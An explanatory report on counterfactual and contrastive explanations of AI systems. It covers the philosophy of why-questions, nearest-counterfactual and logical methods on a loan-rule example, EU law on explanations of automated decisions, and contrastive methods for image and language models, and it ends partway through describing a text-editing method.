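# Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations of AI Systems in Language, Reinforcement Learning and Game Theory

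## What counterfactual and contrastive explanations are

Counterfactual and contrastive explanations account for an AI system's output by comparing it with an alternative, usually one that did not happen. An explanation of a refused loan might compare the application with one that would have succeeded. An explanation of a game-playing program's attack might compare it with the retreat that a spectator expected. Research on these explanations is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' outputs understandable to people. It draws on a dispute among philosophers, most active in the 1980s, over what people are asking for when they ask why.

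A small case is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A bank decides on loans by a fixed rule with five yes-or-no features:

- x1: verified identity
- x2: sufficient income
- x3: a guarantor
- x4: savings
- x5: a phone contract

The program approves an application if x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4)). The phone contract does not affect the decision. A program of this kind, which sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, is a *classifier*. An applicant with none of the five features applies, and the bank refuses.

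The refusal is the *fact*, the output that occurred (P). Approval is the *foil*, the output the applicant asks about that did not occur (Q). A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the actual case that yields a different output. No single change produces one here, because approval requires both verified identity and money, and the applicant has neither. Changing x1 and x2 together leads to approval, as does changing x1, x3 and x4. A *contrast case* is anything someone compares with the actual case. It may be a counterfactual, another action, or the reference input that serves as the baseline for a Shapley-value method, which uses game theory to divide a prediction among features.

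A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have happened if things had been different, such as that the applicant would have got the loan with a verified identity and sufficient income. A *contrastive explanation* answers "Why P rather than Q?" by citing a difference, such as that this applicant has neither a verified identity nor sufficient income, while an approved applicant would have had both. For the loan rule, the two explanations contain much the same information, which is partly why writers in the field use the terms loosely.

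Writers who distinguish the two terms do so in different ways. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves "counterfactual" for the imagined case in which the cause is absent and "foil" for the imagined outcome. Stepin, Alonso and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods*, distinguish explanations by purpose, with a contrastive explanation justifying why the output is not different and a counterfactual one showing how it could be changed. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, classify explanations by the question they answer, and count answers to both "why not?" and "what if?" as contrastive. From here on, this report uses the words as it did in the loan case, so a counterfactual explanation is often one way of giving a contrastive one.

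### The difference condition

AI researchers learned the philosophy mainly through Miller's review. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and concluded that people ask why P happened instead of some Q. He also found that people select one or two causes out of many and find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and that explaining is a social exchange shaped by what each person thinks the other knows. In one experiment that Miller describes, Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked the eyes of people watching two balls collide, and found that the viewers traced the path a ball would have taken without the collision.

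The usual starting point for what makes a good answer to "Why P rather than Q?" is a condition from the philosopher Peter Lipton. As Miller (2018) reports it in *Contrastive Explanation*, the explainer must name something that helped cause P, and no "corresponding event" may have occurred in the case where Q did not happen. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton compares this with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an investigator finds a cause by comparing a case where the effect occurs with a similar one where it does not. For example, if Smith contracted paresis (a late complication of syphilis) and Jones did not, Smith's untreated syphilis explains the contrast, provided that Jones did not have syphilis.

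To apply the condition to the loan, suppose the bank approved a second applicant, who has a verified identity, sufficient income and a phone contract. The two applicants differ in all three features, but the phone contract is not a cause of the decision, so the answer is identity and income. If the second applicant had instead qualified through a guarantor and savings, the answer would have been identity, guarantor and savings.

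Lipton developed the condition as an alternative to David Lewis's view that an explanation of why P rather than Q occurred should cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. Lewis's example was his own visit to Monash University, which he explained by the invitation from Monash. Lipton points out that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton's account instead requires an actual difference between the two histories.

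Lipton acknowledges that this emphasis leaves a gap. His condition works smoothly when there are two actual instances to compare, such as Smith and Jones. But if someone asks why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, there is only one thermometer, and no second history in which to look for an absence. He also leaves open what counts as a "corresponding" event and what to do when several differences are present at once. This matters for AI because most questions people ask a system resemble the thermometer case. The refused applicant is asking about her own application, and there is no approved version of it to compare.

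Miller's structural-model paper fills the gap with a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its causes. For example, a model might have two variables, income and savings. Outside circumstances determine income, and savings equal one tenth of income plus an amount U that stands for everything else. Someone with an income of 30,000 and savings of 4,000 must have a U of 1,000. To find what her savings would have been on an income of 50,000, we change income to that figure, keep U the same, and recalculate savings, which gives 6,000. Setting her savings to 10,000 instead would leave her income at 30,000, because savings do not appear in the equation for income. This direction from cause to effect distinguishes the model from a table of correlations.

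With such a model, the explainer can construct the missing second history. Miller starts from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of cause. Roughly, a set of variable values is a cause of an event if the values and the event both actually occurred, the event would not have occurred had those variables taken other values while certain others stayed as they were, and the set contains no unnecessary values. Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair of value assignments to the same variables. The first is at least part of a cause of the fact. The second uses different values, which are at least part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical setting that the model allows. Values common to both are excluded.

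He illustrates this with a toy classifier for arthropods. A bee and a fly both have six legs and five compound eyes, but the bee has a stinger and four wings, while the fly has no stinger and two wings. The answer to "Why a bee rather than a fly?" therefore consists of two pairs, one for the stinger and one for the wings, and omits the legs and eyes. For the loan, compared with approval through income, the pairs are (identity unverified, identity verified) and (income insufficient, income sufficient).

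Miller counts a cause as an explanation only if it tells the person asking something she did not already know. If the applicant knows that she never sent in her passport, the useful answer is the income. This requirement can have odd results. In one of Miller's examples, about a planning program, the asker could already infer the relevant values from what she knew, so by the definition there is no explanation to give her.

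The model also distinguishes "Why P rather than Q?", which concerns a single situation where fact and foil exclude each other, from "Why P here but Q there?", which concerns two situations that both occurred. The applicant might ask why the bank refused her in March and approved her in May. Her income may have risen, or the bank may have replaced the rule. Miller's definition allows for either, since the two situations may involve different models as well as different inputs. It also covers the case where both outcomes are the same and someone asks why, despite how much had changed. Miller complains that few researchers consider questions of this type, and that many who address contrastive questions give two complete explanations, one of the fact and one of the foil, leaving the asker to find the difference.

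All this assumes that the explainer has a correct causal model. That is a safe assumption for a one-line rule but a demanding one for a large trained system, and much of the work in the field tries to avoid making it.

### What the approaches share

Most of the explanations in this report are post hoc, meaning that the explainer accounts for a finished system's output without redesigning the system to be simpler.

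The system being explained can also be a reinforcement learning agent, which makes a long series of choices. At each step the agent is in a *state*, such as the position of every unit in a strategy game. It takes an *action*, such as building a barracks, and receives a *reward*, a number that measures success, such as one point for a win. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. In *model-free* learning, the agent learns a policy, or estimates of each action's long-run reward, from trial and reward alone, without learning how the environment changes from state to state. This makes it harder to explain why the agent chose one action over another, because it may have estimated the reward of the rejected action but cannot predict the events that would have followed.

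Researchers have gone about the comparison in five main ways. They look for the smallest change to an input that alters the output, state contrasts in ordinary language, compare what an agent's possible actions lead to, trace causal chains through a structural model of the agent's actions (an "action influence model"), or divide a prediction among the features by game theory. These methods have little machinery in common, but the case for each leans on some version of the same five assumptions:

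1. Why-questions have a foil, spoken or unspoken.
2. The explainer can find a suitable contrast case.
3. The difference between the two cases is informative about the system.
4. Someone can put that difference into words that are true of the system.
5. People understand the system better for having the explanation.

The loan rule makes most of these look safer than they are, because anyone can read the rule and check whether "your income was too low" is true of it. Nobody can check a large neural network so directly, and an explanation of it that sounds just as good may be false. Even with the loan rule, the choice of contrast case is unclear, because there are two ways to be approved and the question "Why did you refuse me?" doesn't specify which.

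### Whether every why-question has a foil

Philosophers have raised two objections to the assumption about foils, which is the most philosophical of the five. Some accept that people ask contrastive questions but deny that the contrast adds anything. Others hold that some questions have no contrast.

The argument for foils starts from the ambiguity of why-questions. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* uses the example of a copper sample that burns green. "Why did it burn green?" might mean why it burned green rather than yellow, why it burned at all, or why this sample burned when others did not, and the answers differ. Alan Garfinkel made a similar point in 1981 with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is." This answer explains why Sutton robbed banks rather than something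 else, but not why he was a robber.

Dennis Temple argued in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (1988) that the contrastive and plain readings of a why-question are equivalent. As Miller reports his view, someone who asks "Why P rather than Q?" assumes that P is true and Q is false, so the question just means "Why P and not Q?", an ordinary question about one compound statement.

Lipton has two replies. First, if the contrast only added that P excludes Q, then anything that explained P rather than one excluded foil would explain P rather than any other. But if Johnson took steroids and won a race, the steroids explain why he won rather than Christie, who took none, but not why he won rather than another runner who also took them. Second, Temple's reading fails where fact and foil could both have happened. Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it too, so the contrast can't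 be explained by explaining Smith's illness and adding that it ruled out Jones's.

These replies seem right, though they have less force for a system with only two outputs. Lipton also describes a contrastive question as one that asks for an explanation of P *given* that either P or Q was going to happen. With an arthropod classifier, this condition narrows the question by excluding beetles and spiders. With the loan rule, "Why refused rather than approved?" is no narrower than "Why refused?", because every application ends in approval or refusal. The contrast still adds something to the answer, namely the value that approval would have required. Shan makes a related point about the 2016 American presidential election: Trump's majority of the electoral votes explains why he became president, but someone who asks why he rather than Clinton became president wants to know something about both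 candidates.

The objection that some questions have no foil is harder to answer. Paul Markwick, whose argument Shan takes up, holds that a person who wants to know the mechanism can ask why the copper flame had exactly the colour it had without wondering why it was not red. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whom Miller discusses, also distinguish "plain fact" questions from contrastive ones. They think people ask contrastive questions out of surprise but plain-fact questions mostly out of curiosity, and that a good answer to a plain-fact question follows an unbroken causal chain.

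The standard reply is that the foil is implicit, and that it is simply not-P when there is no other candidate. Victor Gijsbers calls this reply ad hoc, since nothing recommends it except that it saves the theory. According to Miller, Lipton himself showed that answering "Why P rather than not-P?" amounts to giving all the causes of P. Contrastive explanation was attractive because it let one leave out most of the causes, and a foil as wide as not-P removes that benefit.

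Gijsbers proposed in 2018 that both camps are right in a way. On this view, a contrastive explanation is a partial explanation of a plain fact. A full explanation would answer every possible contrast, which no actual explanation does. Shan finds this promising but suspects that it leaves little use for the distinction, and judges that neither original camp has made its case.

That result is not a serious problem for AI researchers, since their methods require only that the questions people ask AI systems usually have a foil. Whether they do is an empirical matter. Miller cites encouraging but thin evidence that they do. In user studies of context-aware applications, Lim and Dey found that "Why not?" questions were common. Someone whom a bank has just refused is plainly asking why they were not approved. But an auditor who wants to know how the bank's software decides whom to refuse in general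 may have no foil in mind, and a full account of the rule would serve her better than any single contrast.

The more pressing difficulty for designers is that a user may have a foil in mind without stating it. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" has many possible foils. Miller notes that "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead. A designer can ask the user which foil she has in mind, guess it from what would normally have happened, or fix it in advance.

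Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, fix the foil in advance. Their program explains the timetable of a hospital scheduling system, and they assume that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than" whose foil is the negation of the event. The program sets up a counterfactual in which the event does not happen and checks which of the hospital's rules would then be broken, each at a set penalty. For example, a night shift with one nurse where the hospital needs three carries a penalty of seven points. The program gives a rule broken in the counterfactual timetable as the reason for the original choice. The negation is a workable foil here because the penalties limit the differences that count to rule violations. The loan rule has no such list of penalties, so an explainer who wants to give the refused applicant a short answer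 needs another way to narrow the differences.

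## The case for the smallest change to the input

One way to narrow the differences is to find the application closest to the applicant's own that the bank would have approved, and tell her how the two differ. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that this serves a person better than an account of how the system works inside. In their example, a refused applicant learns that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with £45,000.

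They give an explanation three aims, based on what a person can do with it: to help her understand the decision, to give her grounds for contesting it, and to show her what to change to get a different result next time. None of these requires her to know the program's internal logic. If the bank has recorded her income wrongly, she knows from the sentence about £45,000 which record to check. Without it, she might have to go through everything the bank holds on her. If the record is right, she can work out whether an expected pay rise justifies a new application.

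The explanation has a general form: the score was p because certain variables had certain values, and if those values had been different and everything else the same, the score would have been p′. This describes only what the program responds to, which may not match how the world works. Wachter and colleagues compare it to trusting someone because they are a Capricorn, where the star sign explains the belief but has nothing to do with whether the person is trustworthy.

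### Finding the nearest counterfactual

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues freeze the weights and adjust the input instead. They look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual application, x′ a candidate counterfactual, f(x′) the model's score for it and y′ the score the applicant wants. The first term penalises a candidate for missing that score, and the second, d, penalises it for being far from x. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second.

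Suppose the score equals a single feature, the applicant has a score of 0 and wants 1, and d is the size of the change. The best compromise is a score of 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.95 when λ is 10, and 0.995 when λ is 100. So the explainer solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. The search can also stop at a local optimum, so the explainer runs it from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

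This kind of search follows the slope of the model's score. The loan rule has no slope to follow because its output jumps from refusal to approval, but there are only 32 possible applications, so anyone can check them all. If each changed feature counts as one step, the nearest approved application adds a verified identity and sufficient income.

Distance is harder to define when features come in different units. Wachter and colleagues divide each feature's change by its *median absolute deviation*, the median distance of people's values from their median, and add up the results. Take five applicants with incomes of £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £90,000. The median is £30,000. The distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, 0, £10,000 and £60,000, so the median absolute deviation is £10,000. If the deviation for years in the current job is two years, a £15,000 rise in income counts as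 1.5 and four more years in the job count as 2. Without scaling, the rise would count as 15,000 and the years as 4.

They showed the effect on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. For one student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, minimizing unscaled squared distance gave a grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6. Grade averages span only a few points, so an absurd change in them counted as small. The scaled measure left the student's grade average unchanged and gave an exam score of 34.9.

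Adding up absolute changes, rather than their squares, also keeps the number of changed features small. With squares, one change of two units adds 4 to the total while two changes of one unit add 2, so the search tends to spread the change across features. With absolute values, both add 2, and the search can put the whole change into the feature that moves the score most per unit of change. The scaling fails for most yes-or-no features because the median deviation is zero when more than half of the applicants share a value. Those features need a weight that doesn't involve dividing by the median deviation.

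The law-school example also exposed bias. Two of the five students were black, and the counterfactuals for both changed their race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals left race the same even though the same network produced their predictions, so a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the network's predictions are independent of race.

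### Five properties and their conflicts

Researchers now judge counterfactuals by several properties, most of which Saleem, Raza and Williams (2026), in *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation*, collect from earlier work:

- Validity: the changed input really does get the desired output.
- Proximity: it is close to the actual input.
- Sparsity: it changes few features.
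- Plausibility: it resembles cases that occur in reality.
- Actionability: the person could make the changes.

A counterfactual can rarely satisfy all five properties fully. In the law student example above, sparsity conflicts with proximity. Using a scaled squared distance produced a counterfactual with a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1, while the sparser counterfactual kept his grades unchanged but required a higher exam score.

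Proximity conflicts with plausibility most sharply in images. With a suitable distance measure, the calculation that finds a counterfactual also finds an *adversarial perturbation*, a change too small for people to notice that makes a classifier mislabel a picture. Wachter and colleagues suggest that the altered pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images, and they thought counterfactuals would not be reliable for images until researchers could describe that space better.

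A plausible counterfactual may be useless to the person who gets it because she cannot act on it. For example, the most similar applicant whom the bank approved might be ten years younger. An actionable counterfactual may also require more changes than the sparsest one. An applicant on a fixed pension cannot raise her income, so changing three inputs (identity, guarantor and savings) may suit her better than changing two (identity and income).

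Validity and proximity conflict over time. The nearest counterfactual lies just on the approved side of the decision boundary, so a slight shift in that boundary when the bank retrains its model can make the counterfactual invalid by the time the applicant returns. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a bank could bind itself by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. Even then, the applicant's changes may affect other features, which raises the causal question of recourse.

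### Generating a set

A bank that does not know which applicants are on a pension can offer several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues generate them by restarting the search from random points and keeping the different solutions it finds. But several restarts may lead to nearly the same solution.

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), published by Mothilal and colleagues in 2020, searches for the whole set of counterfactuals at once. As before, its objective penalises each counterfactual for missing the desired output and for being far from the actual input, but it also rewards the set for being spread out. To measure spread, DiCE gives each pair a similarity of 1/(1 + their distance), arranges the similarities in a table and takes the table's determinant. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity, so it increases as they move apart.

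For the loan rule, suppose distance is the number of features in which two counterfactuals differ. Two identical counterfactuals then have a spread of zero. "Identity and income" and "identity, income and phone contract" differ in one feature, so their similarity is 1/2 and their spread is 0.75. "Identity and income" and "identity, guarantor and savings" differ in three, so their similarity is 1/4 and their spread is about 0.94. This last pair is also more useful, because the phone contract has no effect on the loan decision.

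### Newer versions of the search

The original DiCE needs a differentiable model and, like the method of Wachter and colleagues, solves a new optimization problem for each person. Some researchers instead train a reinforcement learning agent once and reuse its policy. In the version by Saleem and colleagues, the agent starts from the actual case and changes one feature slightly at each step. It receives a reward of 10 if the output flips, minus penalties for the number of features changed and the distance travelled. Saleem and colleagues remove actions that would alter fixed features, such as age, so actionability is a constraint on the search rather than a term in the objective.

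Others had trained such policies before, but Saleem and colleagues added the model's current prediction to what the agent observes. Across seven datasets, their agent produced significantly more valid counterfactuals than an otherwise identical agent without that information. Their use of cosine distance is open to question, because it compares the proportions among features and ignores their overall size. An application with every number doubled would count as no distance from the original.

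*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses only real cases as counterfactuals, choosing the nearest case in the training data with a different label. The counterfactual is therefore plausible, but it may not be valid. Its label comes from the data, so the model may misclassify it and give it the same output as the person asking.

They also propose giving no explanation of the model's output where it has seen too little data to be reliable. Where there is plenty of data but the classes overlap, they propose a counterfactual, since one should be close to the input. In their experiments, counterfactuals did tend to be closer there. Where the classes are well separated, they prefer to rank the features by importance.

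### The logical version

None of these searches guarantees that it has found every way to change the output. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) get that guarantee by treating the model as a set of logical statements instead of measuring distance between inputs. They define two kinds of explanation, which we can call flipping sets and fixing sets.

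A *flipping set*, used to answer "Why not?", is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the output while the other features stay the same. A *fixing set*, used to answer "Why?", is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal when every feature in it is needed, so minimal sets can differ in size.

For the applicant who has none of the five features, the sets are:

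| Kind of set | Sets | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping | {1, 2} | Identity and income would bring approval |
| Flipping | {1, 3, 4} | Identity, guarantor and savings would bring approval |
| Fixing | {1} | Without verified identity, refusal is certain |
| Fixing | {2, 3} | Without income or a guarantor, refusal is certain |
| Fixing | {2, 4} | Without income or savings, refusal is certain |

Every fixing set shares at least one feature with every flipping set. If a fixing set had nothing in common with {1, 2}, the applicant could acquire identity and income without changing any of the fixed features, and the refusal would not be guaranteed. Conversely, if a set of features overlaps every flipping set, holding those features still blocks every route to approval, so the set guarantees refusal. The fixing sets are therefore exactly the minimal sets that overlap every flipping set, and vice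 versa. Ignatiev and colleagues derive this duality from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults. A program that has found all the sets of one kind can use it to compute all the sets of the other.

The applicant learns different things from the two kinds of set. Her unverified identity is a complete reason for the refusal, but verifying it would not get her the loan. The phone contract appears in no set, which proves that it is irrelevant to her case, and a single counterfactual could not have shown this.

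The duality covers only contrasts between an output and its negation. That is enough for a loan, where any application that isn't refused is approved. It does not cover "Why a bee rather than a fly?", because a change that stops the classifier from answering "bee" might make it answer "beetle". However, Ignatiev and colleagues can adapt their search to find flipping sets for a chosen foil.

They tested the method on six datasets, using models built from many small decision trees. Finding every set took an average of 0.1 to 17 seconds per case. Flipping sets tended to be smaller than fixing sets but more numerous. On a German credit dataset, cases had about 67 flipping sets on average, so someone still has to choose which one to show. In another experiment, they trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real 6, changing a single pixel near the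 edge was often enough to flip the answer. The generator sometimes left grey pixels there, and the classifier had learned to detect this defect.

### What European law requires

Wachter and colleagues wrote with the European Union's 2016 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in mind. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only recital 71, in the non-binding preamble, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached.

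In 2017 Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to have a particular decision explained. They read Article 15 as requiring a general overview of the system, and proposed counterfactuals as explanations companies could give beyond what the law required.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since taken a broader view. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) reports that the Court first ruled, in December 2023, that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, at least if its client's decision depends on that score.

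The CJEU considered the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose to her, and the Austrian court's appointed expert thought this included the mathematical formula behind the score.

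The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the customer "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

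The judgment cautiously supports counterfactual explanations. In paragraph 62, the Court observed that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is an option for the national court in a case of this kind, and the formal ruling at the end does not repeat it. In its non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU wrote that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

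So the judgment does not oblige companies to give counterfactuals, and it does not establish that the nearest one is always enough. If the bank told the refused applicant only that identity and income would have brought approval, she would not learn that it also considers guarantors and savings. Giving her both routes to approval would show her all four features that the program uses, and would better fit the Court's requirement that she understand which data went into the decision.

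## The case for explaining contrasts in ordinary language

The refused applicant could understand both routes to approval because the loan program's inputs have names she already knows. An image classifier takes in pixels and a language model takes in long lists of numbers, so the nearest counterfactual may be unusable, such as "pixel 4,071 would have had to be darker." Researchers who treat explanation as a conversation want the contrast put in the listener's own words and limited to what she asked.

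The idea goes back to Miller's finding that people fit their explanations to what they think the other person knows. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) use the example of a job applicant to show how a foil shortens an explanation. An explanation of why the company hired her rather than rejecting her can leave out that she applied, and an explanation of why it hired her rather than another candidate with a degree can leave out her degree. They also argue that when an explanation doesn't state a foil, people assume one, which may differ from the one the method used.

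In a conversation, leaving things out does little harm because the listener can ask again. An applicant told only about identity and income can ask whether a guarantor would do instead. She can't do that with a refusal letter, so a system that answers only once has to be more careful about what it omits.

### Naming what a picture lacks

An early system of this kind explains why a bird in a photograph does not belong to some other species. Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, wanted sentences such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." The direct way to find such a sentence would be to recolour the wings in the photograph and see whether the classifier changed its answer. They considered that too hard to do with natural images, so they worked with descriptions of birds instead. Their system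 receives a photograph and a foil species, and proceeds in three steps:

1. It collects attributes typical of the foil. An earlier model by Hendricks and others writes sentences about photographs of the foil species, and a simple grammatical rule extracts noun phrases such as "black wings".
2. It checks which attributes are missing. A second network, the evidence checker, scores how well each phrase fits the actual photograph, and the system picks the phrase with the lowest score.
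3. It writes the sentence. A rule negates the phrase and attaches it to "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because".

The evidence checker needs examples of phrases that are false of a photograph, but people describe only what they see. Hendricks and colleagues therefore created false phrases by swapping attributes. If someone has described a bird's red eye, for example, then "black eye" is false of that bird. They built one version of the checker that classifies whether a phrase matches a photograph, and another, the "phrase-critic", that first uses a network trained on other photographs to locate what the phrase describes.

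They tested the system on Caltech-UCSD Birds, a set of bird photographs with written descriptions gathered by other researchers. As the foil, they used the species in the most similar photograph of a different species, so that the answer would not be trivial. They mainly measured how often the supposedly missing phrase appeared in people's descriptions of the photograph. This happened 16.3% of the time when they chose a candidate phrase at random, 9.0% with the first checker and 7.4% with the phrase-critic.

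A second measure used a program that guesses the species from a sentence. It was right 54.4% of the time when it read an ordinary explanation. Adding the missing attribute as if the bird had it should mislead the program, and accuracy fell to 36.6% when the phrase-critic chose the attribute and to 39.5% when it was picked at random from the candidates. Most of the effect therefore came from collecting the foil's attributes, and little from checking them.

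The examples support the use of contrasts better than the second measure does. The earlier model's explanation for labeling a bird a Blue Winged Warbler was that it was "a yellow bird with a black wing and a black pointy beak", which also fits a Common Yellowthroat. The new explanation was that the bird is not a Common Yellowthroat because it does not have a black face. Hardly anyone describing a yellow bird would mention that its face is yellow, so this useful detail comes up only when the bird is compared with another species.

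But neither measure involves the classifier that identified the bird. The system doesn't test whether black wings would have changed the classifier's answer, which might have depended on the branch behind the bird. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge that their text is not meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning, and Jacovi and colleagues criticise the method for this. Its sentences teach people about birds, but to learn about the classifier, we need a method that computes the contrast from the classifier itself.

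### Contrasts computed from a text model

A language model predicts the next word of a text from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, consider GPT-2 completing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods for scoring the influence of each input word tend to pick out "from", the word just before the prediction. That explains why the model predicted a verb ending in "-ing", but not why it predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

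Their remedy is to score each input word by how far it favours the actual next word over a foil. In the version based on erasure, they delete one input word at a time and compute

S(w) = [q(t | x) − q(t | x without w)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x without w)]

Here x is the input, w is the deleted word, t is the word the model predicted, f is the foil, and q is the model's score for a possible next word. Suppose deleting "from" lowers the scores of "barking" and "crying" by 4 each, while deleting "dog" lowers "barking" by 3 and "crying" by 0.5. An ordinary erasure score would rank "from" above "dog", 4 to 3. The contrastive score subtracts the drop for "crying" from the drop for "barking", so "from" gets 0 and "dog" gets 2.5. In Yin and Neubig's own results, "dog" also favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking".

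Erasure requires a separate run of the model for every input word. A version that needs less computation estimates the same quantity from the *gradient*, the rate at which q(t | x) − q(f | x) changes with the numbers that represent a word.

Yin and Neubig tested the scores on sentences in which grammar determines which word should matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Overall, the contrastive scores picked out such words better than ordinary scores did, and in most cases their advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. The test assumes that the model relies on the words that decide the answer grammatically. If the model reached the right answer some other way, an accurate explanation would do badly on the test.

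They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Each student saw 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, which gave 4,000 answers. GPT-2 was right in half of the sentences, so always choosing the correct word would have matched its preference only half the time.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
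| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient | 65.6% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions were significantly better on both counts, but the gains in accuracy are small. Stating the foil added about 1.5 points to the share of correct guesses. With erasure, it added 18 points to the share of explanations that the students called useful, a much larger gain than in accuracy. In the sentences where GPT-2 had been wrong, students with contrastive explanations guessed correctly 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

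Jacovi and colleagues perform a similar subtraction inside the model. A neural classifier turns a text into a vector h, a list of numbers, and its last layer has a list of weights for each class. To get a class's score, the model multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results, an operation written w · h. Let u be the weights for the fact minus the weights for the foil. The fact beats the foil exactly when u · h is positive, so the only part of h that matters to this contrast is the part that lies along u:

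C(h) = ((u · h) / (u · u)) u

Suppose a simplified classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies, and h has two entries, 3 for medical vocabulary and 2 for vocabulary about teeth. The weights are (1, 1) for dentist, (1, 0) for surgeon and (0, 0) for accountant. For "Why a dentist rather than a surgeon?", u is (0, 1) and C(h) is (0, 2). The medical vocabulary disappears because it supports both professions equally. For "Why a dentist rather than an accountant?", u is (1, 1) and C(h) is (2.5, 2.5), so both kinds of vocabulary count.

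The entries of a real vector don't have such clear meanings. Jacovi and colleagues therefore remove a word or a concept, project what remains onto u, and measure how far the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil falls. They tested this on a classifier that sorts biographies into 27 professions. Removing gender information lowered the share of "paralegal" against "attorney" by 0.804, where the largest possible fall is 1. The next largest effect, for "professor" against "teacher", was 0.225. In the data, 9% of the paralegals and 62% of the attorneys are men. The contrast shows where the classifier relies on gender, which is more useful to someone trying to fix it than learning that gender matters somewhere.

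The same happened with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the model answered "follows", the words the sentences shared counted heavily against "neither" (0.433) but hardly at all against "contradicts" (0.006). Unlike the bird sentences, these results come from changing the model's own representation, so they are connected to its decision. But the procedure removes only what a linear test can detect in the last layer, so the model may still have used a concept earlier in the network even if that concept had no measured effect.

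### Rewriting the text

A contrastive edit shows which replacement words would have changed a classifier's answer to the foil, while scores show only which words mattered. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) look for a small edit that has this effect and require the edited text to read naturally. This is again a search for the smallest change, with a language model proposing the changes.

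They first train this language model, the editor, by blanking out the words that most influence the classifier, putting a label such as "positive" in front of the text, and having the editor restore the missing words. From this it learns which words go with which label. To explain a decision, they blank out part of the text, put the foil in front, and let the editor fill the gaps. The classifier then labels each result. The search tries blanking different amounts, up to 55% of the text, to find a small amount that is enough to change the label to the foil. It carries the three best candidates into the next round and stops when the classifier gives the foil, or after three rounds.

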